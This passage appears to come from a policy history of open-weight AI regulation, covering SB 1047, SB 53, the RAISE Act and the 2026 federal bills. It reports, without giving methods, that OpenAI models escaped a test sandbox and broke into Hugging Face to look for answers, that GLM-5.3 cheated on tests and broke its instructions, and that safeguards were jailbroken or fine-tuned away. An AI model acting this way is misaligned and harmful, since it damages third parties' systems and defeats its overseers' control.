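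That month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote the definition of a shutdown to cover only derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the final text applied the same limit to the model itself. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer had no duty to shut down a copy that someone else had downloaded. The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

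The amendment met this objection, but many critics kept raising it. Seven weeks later, in the Fortune article *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that a kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Yoshua Bengio replied in Fortune with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He pointed out that the requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, and that legislators had added this limit so that open-source developers could comply.

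### Who answers for a modified model?

The second objection, which was harder to answer, was that a developer might be held responsible if a stranger downloaded its model, removed the safeguards and used it in an attack.

Early versions of the bill made the original developer responsible for a modified model unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing used to train it. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but its staff doubted that any developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe under all fine-tuning below that limit. They cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at about 200,000 tokens. On those figures, someone could alter a model with one 65-millionth as much data as it was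 trained on, and the original developer would still be responsible.

Some people on the safety side feared the opposite result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought that excusing the original developer too easily would be much like having no rules for open models. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he noted that a developer could easily add precautions that were "trivial to undo".

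Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would not count as a developer and so would have no duties. Someone who spent more would take over responsibility only if they also used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and made clear that a developer was liable only if its model had materially helped an attacker.

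These changes protected almost everyone who adapts open models but did much less for the companies that publish them. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model to refuse questions about pathogens, then publishes the weights. Someone removes the refusals for a few thousand dollars, and a third person uses the result to help make a weapon. Under the bill, the person who removed the refusals would have no duties. The company would not have to shut down the copy, but before training the model it would have had to describe how its tests would account for later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards".

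The company would have had a good defence if it had tested a version without refusals and found that it gave little help, but probably a poor one if it had tested only the version that refused. If the tests had shown that the unrestricted model gave serious help, publishing the weights would have been illegal. A company selling access to the same model might still have been able to release it, because it could monitor and restrict its customers.

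Read literally, one clause in the final bill counted a fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million. That would exclude the cheap modifications people were arguing about, and was probably a drafting mistake. The exclusion might not have helped developers much, because the bill also covered harm that the original model had materially enabled.

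Bengio acknowledged that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought a democratic process should decide how much risk to accept, rather than whichever company was most reckless. The amendments had therefore removed the impossible demand and kept the one that safety researchers cared about most, that a company should not publish a model it could not make reasonably safe.

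### Opposition from companies and from the open-source community

"I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told Fortune (2024) that summer. The bill's opponents had different reasons, which people often conflated in the public argument.

ThePrint reported that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and that Meta told Wiener the bill would make California a less favourable place to develop it. OpenAI and Google sold access to their best models and had little stake in open releases of frontier models. Meta had far more at stake because it was the company most likely to publish the weights of a covered model.

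The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made openness a central part of its case. It published an interview on its website with the prediction that legal risk would leave open-source AI research in the United States "completely crushed". The firm invests in start-ups, many of which build on models that larger companies give away. It had also invested in Li's company, World Labs. Lovely complained in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who relied on her article had mentioned this. Li's financial interest is a reason to check her claims, and the one about kill switches was no longer true when she made it. Her point about universities is stronger. The bill placed no duties on students and academics, but they cannot train a model that costs $100 million, so they would lose out if the bill frightened Meta into keeping its weights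 private.

The AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng also campaigned against the bill, as did many academics. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto it on the grounds that it would "stifle open-source AI development" attracted 228 signatures. Academic and commercial objections were sometimes hard to separate. The letter's first signatory, for example, was Ion Stoica of Berkeley, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, which had published an open-weight model that spring.

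The most detailed objections from the open-source community came from Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), who wrote to Wiener a week before the August amendments. They praised his plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give academics and start-ups access to the machines they need, and accepted that developers share responsibility for safety. They asked for changes to four parts of the bill:

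- **"Reasonable assurance".** They found the phrase too vague to comply with. Wiener replaced it.
- **Duties towards derivative models.** They wanted lighter obligations. Wiener reduced them, as described above, but did not remove them.
- **The definition of an open-source model.** They thought it left out models released with some legal or technical limits. It does not appear among the final bill's definitions.
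- **The computing threshold.** They feared that start-ups and universities would soon exceed it, and wanted firm rules for updating it.

The third request shows that these groups were practical about the word "open". The Open Source Initiative was then refusing to call Llama open source because of such limits, but Mozilla and its partners suggested that Wiener work with the Initiative on a definition that covered the whole range of available models.

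Once the bill had passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for many positive changes but still predicted serious harm to open source. Its only specific example was the threshold, which was a weak reason to oppose the final text. The bill required the state to update the number of operations every year and never covered a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million, so as computing became cheaper, a start-up could have passed 10²⁶ operations without being covered. The Assembly committee had seen the opposite danger, that cheap models might one day be able to cause critical harm but fall outside the law because of their cost.

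Eight congressional Democrats from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill, partly because methods for measuring AI risks were "still in their infancy", Roll Call (2024) reported. According to an earlier letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, liability would lead developers to stop releasing open models. Members of the group acknowledged the August amendments but did not change their position.

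### Lessig, Anthropic and the safety coalition

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Its registered supporters included Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which put FAR.AI on the opposite side from EleutherAI, its later partner in safety research. Elon Musk's xAI was the main AI company in favour, according to Astral Codex Ten. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that employees of several leading companies signed a statement of support in September. The signatories included xAI's head of legal and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI.

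Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and the founder of Creative Commons, had the best open-source credentials of the bill's supporters. He, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Lessig then answered the open-source objections one by one in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024).

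Open-source licences usually disclaim the programmer's liability for losses the software causes. Lessig thought this sensible for ordinary economic harm. But the law of negligence also protects people who never accepted the licence, and when the possible harm was mass death, he saw no good reason to exempt software developers from the duty of care that everyone else owes. He also denied that the bill would punish developers merely because someone misused their models, since they would be liable only if they had been careless.

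Lessig was right about both points of law, but he went too far when he wrote that the bill did nothing to restrict access to models. The bill banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have prevented a developer from ever publishing an open-weight model. His reply also did little to ease developers' uncertainty about what reasonable care required of a company that publishes weights. A court might decide that only after a disaster.

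Mozilla and its partners compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Anthropic (2024) rejected a similar comparison in a letter of 23 July. It wrote that a court would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent them. But it argued that an AI developer can train a system to refuse destructive requests, and so should investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them. This argument is less convincing for open weights, because users can undo that training, although the developer still controls whether to publish the model.

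Anthropic did not yet support the bill. It wanted the state to stop prescribing safety measures in advance and instead hold companies liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener adopted the $10 million figure and several other suggestions. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Many people treated this as an endorsement, though it was more hesitant than that. Anthropic sold only closed models, so the duties that worried open developers would have affected it little.

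### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open source. But according to Covington & Burling, he had spoken twelve days earlier of a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", so the campaign had evidently reached him.

He gave two main reasons. One was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, gave this some support. Its main training run took about a thirtieth of the operations that the bill specified, which also put it below the EU's threshold. But this is a reason to regulate more models, including many more open ones, which few of the bill's open-source opponents would have welcomed.

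Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Rules based on how a system is used suit hospitals and banks, which a regulator can inspect, but they are much less useful against someone running a downloaded model at home to plan an attack, because the authorities would not find out until too late.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked a group of experts led by Li to propose new safeguards, Fortune (2024) reported.

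### SB 53

The experts, by then led by Li together with the head of the Carnegie Endowment and a Berkeley dean, published their report in June 2025. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

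| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Must be published and followed, but the company largely decides what is in it |
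| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
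| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 treats publishing weights as one way of deploying a model, so a large company that does this must publish the same safety information as one that sells access. It does not have to show that the model would remain safe after someone else modified it. People who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties under the law unless they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. The law therefore does not address the question of derivative models, and anyone harmed by one would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which Lessig had argued applies anyway.

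Several of those involved in the dispute over SB 1047 were more favourable to its successor, SB 53. Newsom signed it, Li had helped to write the report behind it, and Anthropic endorsed it outright before the final vote. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation. But OpenAI told Newsom that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some Californian bills might unconstitutionally restrict trade between states, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

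Anthropic's position changed less than it might appear, since the company had always wanted developers to choose their own safety measures. But in its August 2024 letter, it had also warned that transparency alone would let a company announce very weak practices and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 is open to much the same criticism, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, but a company can limit that risk by promising little. Open-source developers avoided the threat of liability, and safety campaigners got a law that makes careless releases easier to see but does not forbid them.

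### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. That version would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It also covered some models that other developers made by distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million, so a company could not escape the law by training a cheaper model on a frontier model's outputs.

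Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The revised law drops the ban on risky releases. It is stricter than California's in some respects, since companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours and face fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The law takes effect in January 2027.

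## The fight over open weights in July 2026

By the time New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the most capable models that anyone could download came from China. American businesses used them, and American officials talked about restricting them. The argument intensified in July 2026, when an American laboratory's closed models broke into Hugging Face, a Chinese start-up announced the largest open-weight model so far, and dozens of technology companies asked the federal government not to restrict open weights.

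### How China came to lead in open models

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed with R1 that a Chinese company could give away a model close to the frontier. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-source and open-weight models, partly because it expected some to become standards abroad and wanted those to be American. But Meta, until then the best-known American supplier, turned towards closed models, while Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight ones. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, describes the Chinese models as typically behind the best American ones but cheaper.

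In June 2026 the US government showed how much control it had over closed American models when the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. The order followed an unpublished paper by Amazon on a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity researcher who read the paper, said that Fable refused to review faulty code for security problems but agreed when asked to fix it, according to Goniomma's *Banned for fixing bugs* (2026). Defenders make such requests every day. More than 100 security experts signed a letter that called the order dangerous and noted that other companies' models gave the same results.

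Within days the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the model has 753 billion weights and fills 1.51 terabytes, so running it takes far more than a laptop. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that cost about half as much to run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), was more measured, finding GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. But CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it was released.

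The two events gave each side an argument. Officials had withdrawn a closed model worldwide, which nobody could do to GLM-5.2. They had also shown Anthropic's customers that Washington could cut them off for a reason many experts considered mistaken.

### A closed laboratory's models break into Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of the company's systems. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions but did not know whose model had carried them out.

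Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left off its usual filters to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct access to the internet, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI found no sign that they had any aim beyond solving the test.

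Hugging Face's staff had meanwhile been trying to reconstruct the attack. They first sent the logs to closed models through commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

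Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The incident does show that a laboratory can lose control of a model it has never released. Outsiders had little chance of finding the cause by themselves. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, even OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement.

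But the attack is poor evidence that publishing the weights would have been safer. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it deactivated and encrypted the prototype. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could not have done that, and anyone with enough computing power could have run the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did in the test.

The blocked investigation is better evidence for openness. Hugging Face concluded from it that other companies should have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed laboratory can partly solve the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted service, and OpenAI put Hugging Face on such a programme afterwards. This helps only organisations that were vetted before they needed the service, and they must still send sensitive logs to another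 company.

### Kimi K3 and the companies' letter

On the day of Hugging Face's announcement, the Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model to date, according to The Stack. Developers in a blind comparison preferred its code for web interfaces to that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Moonshot promised to publish the weights at the end of July. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the company acknowledged that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

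The announcement unsettled investors and officials. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could impose sanctions on foreign developers that had stolen from American companies through distillation. Moonshot was accused of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5. Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that several people found this implausible, since Fable 5 had not been out for long and had been offline for part of that time. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", also doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance. His view has some credibility because OpenAI had itself been warning officials about distillation.

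On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and 33 other companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter does not mention China or Moonshot. It presents open-weight models as the successors of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet, and its case for them is mainly economic. It argues that a small business can adapt a model without paying frontier prices, that competition spreads the gains from AI, and that customers can keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

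On safety, the signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that more people should be able to test and strengthen the models society depends on. They wrote, "Openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety." Mozilla's signatories had put forward the same idea before the Bletchley summit in 2023.

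The comparison with open-source software is overstated, as it was in 2023, because outsiders cannot read and patch weights as they can source code. The economic and research arguments don't depend on it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

The letter asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions". It also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, which surprised Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories wanted narrower laws against unlawful copying of closed models.

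The list of signatories grew from 35 to 235 by 2 August and later to about 270. It included longtime defenders of openness such as Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, along with chip makers, cloud companies, investors and defence contractors. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend.

OpenAI signed days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both laboratories were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. This was less of a reversal than it seems. In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models, which the letter does not rule out. Masnick also points out that the absence of the leading laboratories had become a news story, and signing did not commit OpenAI to publishing anything.

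### Amodei's answer

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told senators in 2023 that the open models of the day posed limited risks. On 27 July he published a reply on Anthropic's website, writing that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Whether such a government published the weights made no difference, he argued, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He was also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could increase those dangers, but forbidding American businesses to use them would not help,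 because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling. Amodei expected this to hold back Chinese models whether or not their developers published the weights.
- **Action on distillation.** Training on another model's outputs takes much less computing than starting from scratch. Amodei thought large-scale distillation let Chinese developers get around a shortage of chips and come within a few months of the frontier.
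- **Mandatory testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have them tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

He conceded that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree. He thought China might, since biological weapons threaten it too.

Amodei accepted much of the letter's economic case but disputed its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. This is a good reason not to generalise from software. Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2 shows how a defender can use an open model against a hacker, but it offers no comparable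 way to protect people from a new virus.

He did not say what should happen to an open model that failed the tests. He hoped new training methods might make such models safer, but if they did not, a rule with any force would have to block the release. California's SB 1047 had included a similar requirement. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten called Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Mandatory tests would not ban open weights outright, but they could keep the most capable models closed.

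### Critics and commercial interests

Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, attacked the proposal on distillation. Leading laboratories had trained their own models on whatever they could collect, and Anthropic had paid a large settlement over pirated books. Masnick considered distillation a similar kind of learning and thought it absurd to call it theft. This is a fair charge of inconsistency against anyone who complains about stolen work, but it weakens Amodei's argument less, because that argument is mainly about China's access to computing power. The letter and Amodei also both favored targeted laws as the remedy, though probably with different targets.

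Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, questioned whether closed models are as controllable as their makers suggest. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) argued that a laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared "were never customers". Most leading developers of open models were beyond the US government's reach anyway, and Hugging Face already hosted two million open models.

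The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. Criminals have used ChatGPT for malware and fraud, so some of them are customers, and a company that spots them can close their accounts. But if a comparable Chinese model is free to download, a determined criminal who loses an account can switch to it. American rules on American companies would then slow misuse only until the next good Chinese release. Amodei insisted on global testing, which would address this problem but depended on an agreement that did not exist.

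Both writers also saw a commercial motive. Masnick noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. Krikorian cited Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the revenue, and observed that the loudest warnings came as models became cheap. Lawfare repeated a claim by one unnamed person close to the Trump administration that leading laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban every few months. Amodei's denial covers Anthropic, and one anonymous remark is not enough evidence to reject it.

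The same suspicion applies to the signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and cheap open models threatened their profits. Nvidia gains from every model that needs chips, and Amodei's first proposal would close a large market to it. Many other signatories rent out computing power or build products on models that someone else paid to train. Krikorian sits on the board of Mozilla.ai, so Mozilla's side has an interest too, although Mozilla had defended open software long before anyone made money from language models.

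Given these interests, the claims that suit the speaker need the most scrutiny. They include Nvidia's assurance that open models favour defenders and Anthropic's warning about distillation. Amodei's rejection of a ban deserves more credit, since a ban would have removed some of his company's cheapest competitors. The letter's admission that nobody can take back published weights also deserves more credit.

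### Why many safety groups stayed neutral

Some supporters of open weights suspected that the AI safety community was behind the talk of a ban. In his August essay, Alexander called this a reasonable guess but said that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral". A few had proposed policies that would rule out some open models, but treated this as a side effect. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence is presumably one of these policies.

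Alexander was neutral, although he doubted that open weights could last. He did not think anyone yet knew how to align a powerful AI, so open developers were not undermining a solution that the large companies had already found. If the companies did find one, they would have about six months' lead over the best open model, which they could use to warn people and prepare, with help from their own aligned systems.

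His other reason was political. He argued that people resent preparing for a disaster but will accept almost any precaution after a small one, so campaigners should use their influence only on dangers where the first warning would come too late. He wanted to act in advance against a superintelligent AI planning to seize power, because it would try to give no warning. Criminals with open models, he thought, would probably carry out some expensive hacks first, and governments would then respond.

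He found biological attacks harder to dismiss. He pointed out that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of those by people outside governments killed no one. He expected AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a minor attack would probably alarm governments in time. But he admitted that because bioterrorism is rare and AI is advancing quickly, there might be no minor attack first.

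This strategy fits closed models better than open ones. After an attack, a government can stop the next release, but everyone keeps the model that made the attack possible and any others published before the government acted. Alexander's argument therefore works only if no model released before the first serious incident is capable of causing a catastrophe. He also valued openness because he thought people who own their AI are freer than those who use it on a company's terms. He thought defenders of openness deserved a chance to show they could manage the risk.

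Some people who work on safety took a side. EleutherAI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, signed the letter. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper against releasing the most dangerous models, gave the case for openness some support in October, saying the clearest argument for it was to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Others focused on a separate issue, and on 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signers included Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, whose 2016 email had proposed that OpenAI become less open over time.

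SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, and criticised it for refusing none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI saw GLM-5.2's lack of refusals as a failing, but Hugging Face had needed a model that would not refuse that July.

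### How far behind are open models at hacking?

Alexander's estimate of a six-month lead is important to his case, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure the lead in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, some suitable for beginners and some requiring ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

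AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warned that it had only a few simulated networks, which lacked the defenders and alarms of a real one. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The test could not show whether open models would match the big improvement AISI had seen in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Results from Kimi K3, the largest open model but evidently not the most dangerous one, at first suggested that open models would not do so soon. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in a joint US–UK evaluation of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20 such break-ins with their safeguards off.

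Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. The company announced it on 14 August, having trained it specifically to find security flaws, and delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 in a similar way, but over a much longer period. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai admitted that it would lose control of the model after release, but argued that the world needed "an open shield" as well as open targets. The company said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects. The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen described the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's policy of giving only a limited number of users access to Mythos.

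Anthropic's researchers then tested the published model and concluded, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), that it could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Vonk (2026) summarises the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 turned a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 tasks with other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed at all of them.

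| Open model | Closed model of similar hacking ability | Kind of test | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Building complete attacks | 4 to 5 months |

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. This comparison matters mainly for people who use the model through Z.ai's service, because someone with the weights can remove the safeguards by further training. Vonk puts the cost of doing so at about $1,200.

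In the months before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic had let trusted defenders search important software with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws. This gave defenders a short head start, but a known flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders too, but judged that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do.

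Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and signed the July letter through it, was not persuaded. On 6 October he pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the more than a month since its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a complete log of the intrusion, but learned which model was involved only because OpenAI came forward.

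Joshua Saxe, a security commentator, combined the two positions. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he took the danger from open models as seriously as Anthropic did, but wanted people to stop concentrating on keeping frontier models away from attackers. That is hard to dispute for models already on the internet, though it does not settle whether developers should publish the next one.

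GLM-5.3 also raised fears of loss of control, which had been a minor issue in the dispute over hackers. The security company Irregular tested the model in October. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed some multistage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions. OpenAI's models had also searched for test answers in July, but OpenAI could restrict access to its prototype, whereas Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3.

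## Open weights in the federal bills of late 2026

No federal law required Z.ai to have GLM-5.3 tested before Americans could download it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would set up such tests for the most advanced models. Each would let the government block a model it considered dangerous, but that power is of little use once a model's weights have been published.

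### Three bills with a similar structure

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ over who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission to release a model.

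| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Before release | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

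The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release. CAISI, the government centre that assessed GLM-5.2, could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. The bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, announced a discussion draft on 2 December.

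Trahan wrote the first FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, in July. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Obernolte has not formally joined the November revision, which adds self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who had questioned Meta about LLaMA, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill is unusually direct about openness, defining deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have much the same effect without using the words "open source".

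### One open model under the three bills

Suppose an American company trains a model that uses 200 billion weights for each token, on 100 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company publishes the weights. Someone else then trains away the model's refusals and posts the modified copy online. This extra training uses 100 million tokens and takes a millionth as much computing as the original.

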